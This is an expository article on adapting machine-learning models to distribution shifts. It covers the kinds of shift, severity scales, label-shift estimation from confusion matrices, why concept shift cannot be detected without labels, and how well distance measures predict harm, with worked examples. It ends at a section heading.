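# Adapting models to distribution shifts of different kinds and severity

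## What a distribution shift is, and what adaptation has to work with

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An image recogniser for cars may learn from daytime pictures and then have to work at night. A diagnostic tool may learn from the patients of a few hospitals and then be used in a region with a different mix of diseases. Accuracy often falls in such cases, sometimes to almost nothing. Adaptation is the attempt to restore it by adjusting the existing model instead of training a new one. Which adjustment works depends on what has changed, how much it has changed, and how many labelled examples are available from the new setting.

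The original data come from the source distribution, where labelled examples are usually plentiful. The new data come from the target distribution, where labels are usually scarce. The definitions all use the same example, a classifier that sorts photographs of animals into ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. Its training photographs of dogs show only poodles and terriers.

### The kinds of shift

Write x for an input, here a photograph, and y for its label. The source data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of drawing this photograph together with this label. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

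p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the left-hand product, p(x) describes which photographs turn up, and p(y|x) describes which label is right for a given photograph. In the right-hand product, p(y) describes how common each class is, and p(x|y) describes what photographs of that class look like. We write q for the same quantities in the target distribution. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same from p to q.

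Under covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input), the photographs change but the labelling rule does not, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Noisy photographs are the usual example, since a grainy dog is still a dog. Photographs of Dalmatians are another example if the training data contained none, since the labelling rule already counted Dalmatians as dogs.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same, so q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of dogs and cats might be used at a shelter that takes in nine dogs for every cat.

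Under concept shift, the correct label for a given photograph changes, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also requires p(x) to stay the same. For example, reversing the numbering of the ten classes, so that 0 becomes 9 and 9 becomes 0, makes every old label wrong without changing the photographs.

Label shift also changes p(y|x), because by Bayes' rule q(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) q(y). For example, if a blurred photograph is as probable among dogs as among cats, the chance that it shows a dog is one half when the classes are equally frequent and nine tenths at the shelter, even though dogs and cats look the same in both settings. Under label shift, unlike concept shift, this whole change follows from one number per class, the ratio q(y)/p(y). Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized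 Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, consider label shift the more tractable problem for a similar reason: labels have far fewer dimensions than inputs.

New classes are a separate matter because the same ratio is undefined for them. If the target contains foxes and the source had none, then p(fox) = 0. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues write that there is no way to reason properly about such a class without prior knowledge. The term "label shift" is used inconsistently, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates it with an added class, although its own definition holds p(x|y) fixed, and p(x|y) has no source value for a class without source examples. It is cleaner to treat new classes as a new task, for which the model needs new outputs as well as new data.

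Covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) and q(y|x) agree, but checking this requires comparing them at the same x, and a very noisy photograph may never occur in the source. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definition of a change in the labelling rule breaks down where source and target inputs do not overlap. It instead matches source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport (moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement), compares the label distributions within each matched pair, and averages the results. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also adopts this approach in a general form. Until someone makes this comparison, "the noise leaves the labels alone" is an assumption about pictures that the source data do not contain, though a very safe one for mild grain.

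Real shifts also combine different kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate and label shift as the most popular assumptions, partly because they keep the computation manageable, and notes the criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common adaptation tasks. It studies a shift that arises when one follows the other. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for label shift, has a strict version, in which source and target photographs come from the same pool and only the class frequencies differ, and a relaxed version, in which the appearance of the classes also differs between source and target.

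### A second classification, by place in the network

Researchers who experiment with neural networks also often sort shifts by the stage of processing they correspond to. When a network processes a photograph, its early layers work on local pixel patterns, later layers work on more abstract features, and the last layer maps features to labels. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes input-level, feature-level and output-level shifts. Its input-level cases are corrupted images. Its feature-level cases are new subtypes of known classes, taken from the *BREEDS* benchmark suite (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020). *BREEDS* groups the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader classes and gives the source and target different members of each. The output-level cases include CIFAR-Flip,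 which takes the ten-class photograph collection CIFAR-10 and replaces each label y with 9 − y.

The output level also includes spurious correlations, in which a feature predicts the label in the source data without determining it. If nearly all the training dogs stand on grass and nearly all the cats lie on sofas, a classifier can score well by recognising grass, and then fail on a dog indoors. Lee and colleagues use CelebA, where the spurious correlation is between hair colour and gender, and their target is a subset with equal numbers of each of the four combinations.

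| Change for the animal classifier | What stays the same | Formal kind | Level in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | The right label for each animal | Covariate shift | Input |
| Dalmatians among the dogs | The right label for each animal | Covariate shift | Feature |
| Nine dogs for every cat | The look of each class | Label shift | No level of its own |
| Reversed class numbers | The photographs | Concept shift | Output |
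| Dogs no longer on grass | The right label for each photograph | Covariate shift, if class frequencies hold | Output |
| Foxes appear | The old classes, at best | New task | No level of its own |

The two classifications do not map one to one. Covariate shift appears at all three levels, and the output level contains two formally different kinds of shift. The example of dogs on sofas is hard to place. It is a covariate shift, because the right label for the whole photograph has not changed. But the label that goes with a given background has changed a great deal, so for a model that relies on the background, the practical effect is close to that of a concept shift. The remedy may lie in the last layer, where the network weighs features it already has.

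Lee and colleagues use "label shift" for a changed mapping from features to labels, whose standard name is concept shift. Their placement of natural cases is a judgement, though a sensible one. They put tissue images from different hospitals near the input level because the lighting differs, and satellite images of different regions near the feature level because building shape and spacing differ.

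### What the new setting may offer

Besides the original model, someone adapting it may have the source data, a stream of unlabelled target inputs, a few labelled target examples, or some mixture of these. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (Xue, Payani and colleagues, 2023) uses 2 to 32 labelled target examples per class and a large source set. In test-time adaptation, the model uses an unlabelled stream to update itself while in use, for instance by making its predictions more confident.

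How much data adaptation needs depends partly on which candidate classifiers the available data can rule out. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows this with points in a plane, where the learner knows that one of the two coordinates is enough to classify both source and target, but not which one. For the animal classifier, suppose the two coordinates are fur colour and body shape, and shape is the right one. If colour misclassifies the source photographs, source data alone are enough to rule it out. If both work perfectly on the source, the learner needs target data. Unlabelled photographs are enough when the target animals have unfamiliar colours but familiar shapes, because only shape places the new animals near the old ones. But if the target combines familiar colours and shapes in new ways, such as a dog's colour on a cat's body, the two candidates give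 conflicting answers and the learner needs a few labels to tell which is right.

All of this assumes that some feature exists under which one labelling rule fits both distributions. Reversed labels violate that assumption. A pure concept shift also leaves the input distribution p(x) unchanged, so no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect it. On CIFAR-Flip, where the labels are reversed, the unadapted model of Lee and colleagues scored 0%.

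### What adaptation can change in the model

A deep classifier can be treated as a feature extractor g, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers, followed by a final linear layer or "head" v, which turns those numbers into class scores. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares the two most popular ways of training such a model on new data. Full fine-tuning starts from the old weights and continues training all the weights in g and v. A linear probe freezes g and trains only a new head, so it can reweight the existing features but cannot create new ones. An intermediate option is surgical fine-tuning, which trains one contiguous group of layers and freezes the rest.

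LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the update in a different way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each chosen weight matrix W frozen and add to it a trainable product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The method also multiplies BA by a constant, which acts roughly like a learning rate. Because BA has rank at most r, the update can change a layer's output along at most r directions.

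LoRA reduces the number of trainable values per matrix from dk to r(d + k), as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) explains. With a rank of 4, a square matrix 12,288 wide, as in the language model GPT-3, has 98,304 trainable values instead of about 151 million. After training, one can add BA to W once, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on language models, but it can be applied to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix.

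Many image networks also contain batch normalisation layers (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*), which matter under a shift. During training, such a layer subtracts from each internal value its mean over the current small batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, it instead uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance from the training data, so a network trained on clean photographs normalises noisy ones with the statistics of clean ones.

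### Two experiments that readers confuse

Studies of adaptation use two experimental designs. In one, the experimenter fine-tunes the model on labelled data from the target distribution and tests it on other data from that distribution. Lee and colleagues, for example, train a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, fine-tune it on 1,000 images with a given corruption, and test it on other images with the same corruption. This design measures how well fine-tuning on a small target sample restores the model's performance.

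In the other design, the experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model on one dataset and tests it on a shifted one not used in fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 that reaches 98% accuracy there and 82% on STL, a different photograph collection. The pretraining data, the fine-tuning data and the shifted test data each come from a different distribution. The design measures how much of the model's general competence remains after fine-tuning on a specialised dataset.

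The two designs are easy to confuse because both groups use some of the same benchmarks. Living-17, one of the BREEDS tasks, has seventeen classes of living things, with different subtypes in source and target. Lee and colleagues fine-tune all weights on the target subtypes, which raises accuracy on those subtypes from 80.7% to 92.8%. Kumar and colleagues reserve the shifted subtypes for testing. Findings that full fine-tuning helps in one design and does harm in the other are therefore compatible.

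The target subtypes in Living-17 were probably not new to the network Lee and colleagues used, because it had been pretrained on ImageNet, the collection from which BREEDS takes its subtypes. Santurkar and colleagues instead trained only on the source subtypes, and accuracy dropped by more than 30% in most cases, while human annotators' accuracy fell only slightly.

### Severity

Severity is the size of a shift. In its simplest form, it is a position on an ordered scale within one kind of shift. The best-known scales come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. This benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression.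 CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions and severity levels to CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant these images for testing only. They warn that a network trained on them will look more robust than it is, and they provide four extra corruption types for tuning methods. Adaptation experiments that fine-tune on corrupted images deliberately break this rule, because they test whether a model can learn one known corruption rather than whether it withstands unknown ones. Their scores therefore should not be compared with ordinary robustness scores.

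The levels rank severity within one corruption type and mean little across types. Fog often hides the animal more than a brightness change at the same level does. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by adding up a model's errors over the five levels of a corruption and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. This makes the totals more comparable, but the same level can still mean different severity for different corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026), which tested the image model CLIP, found visible damage from level 3 onwards for Gaussian noise, but only from level 4 for shot noise, the graininess caused by the discrete nature of light.

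At the highest severity, the kind of shift becomes unclear. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the corruption often obscures the object. If nobody can see a dog in an image labeled "dog", p(y|x) has changed even though the label has not, and adapting the model cannot recover the lost information.

BREEDS instead sets severity by how broadly it groups classes. Grouping only very similar classes gives a milder shift between subtypes, while broad groups such as "mammal" or "appliance" give a harsher one. Neither benchmark gives a way to convert a step on this scale into a level of noise. Comparing severity across kinds of shift requires measuring the distance between distributions, and even that distance is not the same as the harm to a model. For example, reversing the labels of CIFAR-10 changes no pixels, but the model loses all of its accuracy.

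## Diagnosing the kind of shift and its severity

People adapting a model usually have held-out labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. With these they can measure how far the inputs have moved and, if the shift is a label shift, estimate the new class frequencies. Without target labels, they cannot tell whether the old labelling rule still holds, and the distance the inputs have moved is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model has lost. A few dozen target labels help with both problems.

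### Estimating a label shift from the model's errors

Consider a classifier that screens patients for a disease. Half of the source patients have the disease. On held-out source data, the classifier flags 90% of the patients who have it (the positives) and 20% of those who do not (the negatives). In the target, it flags 34% of patients. This does not mean that 34% of them are ill, since some flags are false alarms and some ill patients get no flag. But suppose the classifier still flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives. If π is the share of positives in the target, then

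0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34

This gives 0.7π = 0.14, so π = 0.2, meaning a fifth of the target patients are positive. Dividing each class's share in the target by its share in the source gives a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positives and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negatives. These weights are the ratios q(y)/p(y) that describe a label shift, and we can use them to reweight the source data for retraining.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the calculation to any number of classes. They use the classifier's confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that the classifier assigns to class i and that really belong to class j. If μ lists the shares of target inputs that the classifier assigns to each class, and w lists the unknown weights, then

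μ = Cw, and so w = C⁻¹μ

For the screening classifier, the two rows of μ = Cw are

0.45 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.34

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 1.6 = 0.66

The 0.45 is 90% of the half of the source that is positive, and the 0.10 is 20% of the half that is negative.

The method works because a classifier's output depends only on the input. If the inputs within each class have the same distribution in the target as in the source, the classifier's error rates within each class also stay the same. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its error rates are known. Besides label shift, Lipton and colleagues assume that the source contains every target class and that the confusion matrix C is invertible.

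The true share can also be higher than the share the classifier flags. In Lipton and colleagues' opening example, 0.1% of the training patients have pneumonia, and months later the classifier flags 5% of patients. They suspect the real figure is higher, because a classifier trained when a disease was rare tends to decide against it in doubtful cases.

#### When the estimate fails

Small samples are the most common problem. In the screening example, the last step divides by 0.7, the gap between the two flag rates, which magnifies any sampling error. With 100 target patients, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the observed share of flags and about 7 for the estimated share of positives. With a weaker classifier that flags 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the divisor is 0.1 and the standard error of the estimate grows to about 50 points, which makes the estimate useless.

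The error bound of Lipton and colleagues has the same structure. With n labelled source examples, m target inputs and k classes, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here σ is the smallest singular value of C. It is close to zero when the classifier can hardly tell some classes apart. If the classifier cannot tell them apart at all, C has no inverse. One can then merge the confused classes, or build C from the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. Computing σ requires only source data, so one can check it before any target data arrive.

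Small samples can also produce impossible answers. If the screening classifier happened to flag only 15% of a small target sample, the equation would give −7% positives. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues object that the inverse of an estimated matrix can be arbitrarily far off when the sample is small. They estimate the departure from equal weights, θ = w − 1, with a penalty on large values, and then use only a part of it:

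w = 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1

In the screening example, λ = 0.5 would change the weights from 0.4 and 1.6 to 0.7 and 1.3. Their rule of thumb is to apply the estimated weights in full if the number of target inputs exceeds a threshold, and otherwise to leave the source data unweighted. The threshold is lower when the classifier is better or the expected shift is larger. In their experiments with few target inputs, partial weights raised accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights.

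A change in p(x|y) is worse, because more data do not help. Suppose the target clinic has a poorer scanner, so the classifier flags only 60% of positives there but still 20% of negatives. If 35% of patients are positive, it flags 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 34% of patients, the same share as before. The method again estimates that 20% are positive, so the weights are wrong however many patients the clinic sees. The calculation does not reveal the error, because one equation with one unknown has a solution for any share of flags. Only a share below 20% or above 90% would look suspicious in a large sample.

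Lipton and colleagues propose a check that uses the examples' features as well as the classifier's decisions. It compares the average features of the source examples, weighted by the estimated weights, with the average features of the target inputs. Under a label shift, the two averages should agree up to sampling error. Images from the poorer scanner would probably fail this test because they differ from the old ones within each class.

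Comparing the classifier's outputs on source and target data is also an easy way to check whether anything has changed. If label shift and the other two assumptions hold, the outputs have the same distribution in both settings exactly when the class frequencies match. Lipton and colleagues removed half of the fives from the training and validation sets of a collection of handwritten digits. Comparing outputs detected the difference more often than a standard test on the images, which works in hundreds of dimensions. They suggest correcting the classifier only after such a test has found a shift, because an unnecessary correction can make it worse.

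### Two explanations for the same inputs

Even a perfect record of the target inputs may not show which kind of shift produced them. Suppose the source data for the dog and cat classifier has equal numbers of both, and 20% of the photographs in each class are so blurred that dogs and cats look alike. The classifier is then used at the animal shelter, where 72% of the photographs clearly show dogs, 8% clearly show cats and 20% are blurred.

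| Target photographs | Share of all photographs | Dogs among them under label shift | Dogs among them under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dogs | 72% | All | All |
| Clearly cats | 8% | None | None |
| Blurred | 20% | Nine in ten | Half |

The same unlabelled photographs could result from a label shift or a covariate shift. Under label shift, 90% of the shelter's animals are dogs, both overall and in the blurred photographs. Under covariate shift, 82% of the animals are dogs, and a blurred photograph is still equally likely to show a cat or a dog. A classifier that answers "dog" for every blurred photograph is 98% accurate overall under label shift and 90% accurate under covariate shift.

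*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine target accuracy only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together fix a single labelling rule for the target. So no method for estimating accuracy without labels works for every kind of shift, and each relies on some assumption about the shift, whether or not its users know it.

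That assumption has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues repeat a rule from earlier work on causality, which is to assume label shift when predicting causes from effects and covariate shift when predicting effects from causes. A disease causes symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption for diagnosis. An epidemic, for example, makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. The rule is helpful, but if an unobserved factor influences both the inputs and the labels, neither assumption holds exactly.

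### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a concept shift

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives a medical example of a pure concept shift. A model uses age, general health and similar data to predict whether a flu patient will recover or develop complications. After training, the definition of "complication" widens to include further outcomes, so some of the old answers are now wrong even though the patients are the same as before.

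No detector can find a change in how labels are defined without target labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same. A detector without target labels has only the source data and unlabelled target inputs. These have the same distribution whether or not the definition changed, so the detector raises an alarm equally often in both cases. Its chance of catching a changed definition therefore equals its false alarm rate, however many target inputs it receives.

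The confusion-matrix method fails in the same way. On CIFAR-Flip, where the labels are reversed, it would give every class a weight of 1, indicating no shift, even though the model gets every answer wrong.

Research on data streams, where the problem is called concept drift, meets the same limit. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes a detector for streams without labels, acknowledges that such detectors can only use changes in p(x). *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticizes existing detectors for reacting to any change in the inputs, even one that makes no difference to the classification. It proposes to take the classifier into account and claims that this tracks changes in p(y|x) indirectly, without labels. The criticism is fair, but the method can only track changes in the labels that happen to come with a change in the inputs. Many real changes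 are of this kind, so such a detector may be useful in practice, although the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the labels are unchanged.

### Severity scores and the Wasserstein-1 distance

When the inputs do change, it seems natural to measure by how much and to treat the largest changes first. A common measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. For single numbers, such as traffic speeds, it has a simple form:

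W₁(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ |F_μ⁻¹(u) − F_ν⁻¹(u)| du

Here μ and ν are the two distributions, and F_μ⁻¹(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the readings in μ lies. When both sides have the same number of readings, the distance is the average absolute difference between readings of the same rank, with the lowest paired with the lowest and so on. Speeds of 30, 50 and 70 mph compared with 40, 50 and 60 mph differ by 10, 0 and 10 mph, so the distance is 6.7 mph. The distance has the same units as the readings, so a distance in miles per hour can't be compared with one in numbers of vehicles.

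*TSDS-Toolbox* (2026), a software package for comparing time-series datasets, uses "Wasserstein distance" differently, to mean the distance between Gaussian approximations of two datasets. This distance depends only on the means and covariances, so it is zero for two datasets that agree in both but differ in shape, even though their Wasserstein-1 distance is positive.

#### An audit of frozen forecasting models

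Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether the size of a shift predicts harm. They used two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without fine-tuning them. The models forecast the next 12 readings of each traffic sensor from its last 512. Two of the three datasets, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, record speeds, and the third, LargeST-SD, counts vehicles. For each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in a different location, giving nine shifts in total. The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in each model's mean absolute error for each shift.

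| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | New location | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | New location | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
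| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | New location | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In seven of the nine settings, neither model's error rose. The largest increase, 29% for Chronos-2, came on LargeST-SD weekends, which have the lowest distance in their dataset. Off-peak hours have the highest distance in all three datasets, and both models improved on them. After scaling the distances within each dataset and averaging the two models, Bishi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.47 between distance and harm (p = 0.20). Nine points are too few to establish that larger shifts do less harm, but they are hard to reconcile with a strong positive relation. Two other measures, the difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions), were no better at predicting harm.

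Part of the negative correlation probably arises because some traffic is easier to forecast. The historical average, a simple baseline, also makes smaller errors off-peak. When Bishi and colleagues measured harm as the loss of a model's advantage over this average, the correlation was near zero (+0.02). LargeST-SD weekends were still the worst of the nine, but the new location in METR-LA no longer counted as a failure. Whether a shift appears harmless also depends on the error measure. On LargeST-SD off-peak, when few vehicles pass, the relative error of Chronos-2 rose by 63% although its absolute error fell.

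#### Why a model can ignore a large shift

Both models standardise their input before forecasting, and Bishi and colleagues use this to explain how a large distance can be harmless. Let x be the recent readings of one sensor, m(x) their mean and s(x) their standard deviation, which must not be zero. The model subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, applies its network g, and reverses the two steps:

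f(x) = s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + m(x)

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x), so the standardised input is (ax + b − a·m(x) − b)/(a·s(x)) = (x − m(x))/s(x), the same as before. The network g therefore gives the same output, and reversing the steps with the new mean and standard deviation gives

f(ax + b) = a·s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b

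If every speed rises by 20 mph, including those to be forecast, the forecasts also rise by 20 mph and the error stays the same. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 20 mph, and it would grow without limit for larger changes. If the readings double, the absolute error also doubles, but the error relative to the size of the readings stays the same. The released models match the proof's predictions to within 1%, and Bishi and colleagues attribute Chronos-2's deviations to rounding.

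The proof covers only models that standardise each input by its own mean and standard deviation. Image networks whose batch normalisation uses fixed training statistics lack this protection, as do the traffic models in the audit that normalise with constants from their training data.

The proof shows why large distances can be harmless, but not why the weekends were harmful. Removing level and scale from the readings before measuring the distance did not help; the correlation was then −0.56. A likelier reason is that the distance ignores the order of the readings, which a forecaster depends on. Shuffling a day's traffic at random would not change its Wasserstein-1 distance to any other data.

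The models needed weekend training data on LargeST-SD. Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet, a forecasting network for road sensors, on equally large samples with and without weekend data. Its weekend error was about 15 vehicles per 15 minutes with weekend data and 29 without it. They also adapted Chronos-2 to the unlabelled weekend inputs, but its error rose from 26.1 to 27.8.

The audit is limited to traffic data and two models, which may have seen some of the data in pretraining. One of the seven harmless results, the new location in LargeST-SD, changes sign when the experimenters group the sensors differently. For TimesFM, the increase on LargeST-SD weekends could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2% to 20%. Bishi and colleagues do not claim that every measure of severity fails. They cite a comparison across separate time-series datasets in which the correlation between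 Wasserstein distance and model loss exceeded 0.60. Separate datasets differ in many more ways than the weekdays and weekends of one road network, so both findings can be right.

### Evidence that distance tracks harm

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from images. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained image models on one dataset at a time and measured how much accuracy they lost on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They compared this drop with the optimal transport dataset distance (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020), which is the smallest total change needed to turn one labelled dataset into another. The change for each example depends on how far its features move and how different the two classes look. Unlike the Wasserstein-1 distance between inputs, this distance requires labels for both datasets.

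With full fine-tuning, the correlation between distance and remaining ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.64 to −0.77 across four pretrained models. With a linear probe, it ranged from −0.36 to +0.10, as one would expect, since freezing the features limits how much accuracy the model can lose. These correlations are based on five datasets. The table shows results for the model with the −0.64 correlation, which had 79.2% ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning.

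| Dataset used for fine-tuning | Distance between pixels | Distance between features | ImageNet accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (a new collection in the style of the original) | 0.53 | 1.18 | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 1.50 | 1.59 | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that models find hard) | 0.49 | 1.66 | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.72 | 1.67 | 69.8% |
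| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 0.48 | 1.89 | 74.4% |

The two distances are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters. That order depends heavily on the measure, since ObjectNet is the closest of the five datasets to ImageNet in pixels but the farthest in the model's features. Only the feature distance correlates with lost accuracy, and that correlation depends on ImageNet-V2, which is nearly a copy of ImageNet. Over the other four datasets, it is about +0.07. So for this model, the figures show that fine-tuning on data very close to the original does little damage, but they can't be used to rank the more distant datasets by damage.

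The two studies also measured different harms. Hwang and colleagues measured forgetting, which is damage from adapting to the new data, whereas the traffic audit by Bishi and colleagues measured the error of unadapted models on the new data. Hwang and colleagues report that distance had no consistent relation to accuracy on the other shifted datasets after fine-tuning. Their result is little help in deciding whether a model needs adapting at all, but it is a reason to check old skills carefully after adapting to distant data.

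Layer normalisation standardises the internal values of each input separately, then applies a learned scale and offset. In *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*, Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tune only these scales and offsets, along with a new classifier on top. They argue that fine-tuning moves the parameters in proportion to the distance between source and target. This is largely an assumption, which they call a reasonable approximation.

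Their main quantity is the Fine-tuning Shift Ratio:

distance from the source to the target training sample / distance from the source to the whole target

Tan and colleagues measure both distances with a Wasserstein distance. A ratio of 1 is meant to indicate that the training sample represents the target well, but it is more a necessary sign than a sufficient one, since a sample can lie at the right distance from the source but in the wrong direction. When the ratio is not 1, they multiply the learned scales by a factor to compensate. In 1,815 small simulations, the best factor improved accuracy in 73% of cases, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The best factor tended to be larger when the ratio was smaller.

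This is weaker evidence about harm than it may appear. With real images, Tan and colleagues usually could not compute the ratio because the pretraining data were too large or not public, so they inferred it from the factor that worked best on the test set. They also contradict themselves, saying in one place that unfamiliar targets give a lower ratio and in another that they give a higher one. Finally, they say that success depends on how well the sample represents the target, not on how far the target is from the source. That is a good reason to collect a varied sample, but it does not show that distance predicts lost accuracy.

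Distances are most promising when calibrated against observed errors. *DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several distances between time-series datasets with the errors of models transferred from one dataset to another. The distances often disagreed. For example, three placed a dataset of COVID deaths close to one of quarterly tourism figures, while a fourth placed them far apart. No single distance was best for every task, so Liu and colleagues learned a weighted mixture from pairs of datasets with known transfer errors. This raised the average correlation with error on test data by about 10%. Unlike an ordinary distance, the mixture can also reflect that transfer between two datasets may work well in one direction but not the other.

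### Which measurements to take, and what a few labels add

The classifier's outputs are the easiest thing to monitor, and a change in how often it predicts each class is a good reason to look further. Where classes cause the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, it is worth computing the confusion-matrix estimate, the singular value that shows whether that estimate is reliable, and the feature comparison that tests for label shift. A distance between old and new inputs is less useful. It can suggest which new data to inspect first, preferably when measured in the model's own features, but a low value does not mean that the model is safe. It also does not show what to change in the model. A diagnostic for robot policies aims to do this by predicting which regions of the network need tuning.

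A labelled target sample directly measures the drop in accuracy. With 50 labels drawn at random, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 95% to 60% but not one from 95% to 92%. Detecting a drastic concept shift takes even fewer labels. If a model that was 95% accurate gets ten random examples wrong in a row, the labels or the inputs have almost certainly changed.

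Labels can also help distinguish between explanations that fit the unlabelled data equally well, and they are most useful for examples where the explanations predict different labels. In the screening example, a flag rate of 34% could mean that 20% of the target patients are positive, or that 35% are positive and the scanner is poorer. About 3% of unflagged patients would be positive in the first case and about 21% in the second, so testing 30 of them would find about one positive or about six. At the animal shelter, labelling 20 blurred photographs would show about 18 dogs under label shift and about 10 under covariate shift. Samples chosen this way are not random, so they should not also be used to estimate overall accuracy.

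Unlabelled data are more useful when some labels are also available. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) simulated a pure concept shift and found that tests on the labelled examples were clearly more likely to detect it when combined with a test that also used unlabelled inputs and a model's predictions for them. The labels supply the evidence about p(y|x) that the inputs lack, so this result is consistent with the impossibility argument.

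If the target contains known conditions, such as weekdays and weekends or different hospitals, each should have its own labels, because an average over all of them can hide a failure in one. In the traffic audit, even the weekend average hid a difference between days, as the error of Chronos-2 rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays. It also helps to test a simple baseline on the same labels. Bishi and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the best available method separately for weekdays and weekends. They chose Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends, which reduced the weekend error from 26.1 to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes without any change to the model.

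## How much a large familiar dataset is worth on a new task

Target labels can be used to train a new model as well as to test the old one. Suppose a hospital has 500 labelled scans of its own and a million from elsewhere. To decide which set would train the better classifier, it can estimate how many of its own scans the million are equivalent to. Statisticians have derived formulas for this number, and experimenters have measured it for pretrained models. It depends on the kind and size of the shift, and it changes as the target sample grows.

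### The transfer exponent

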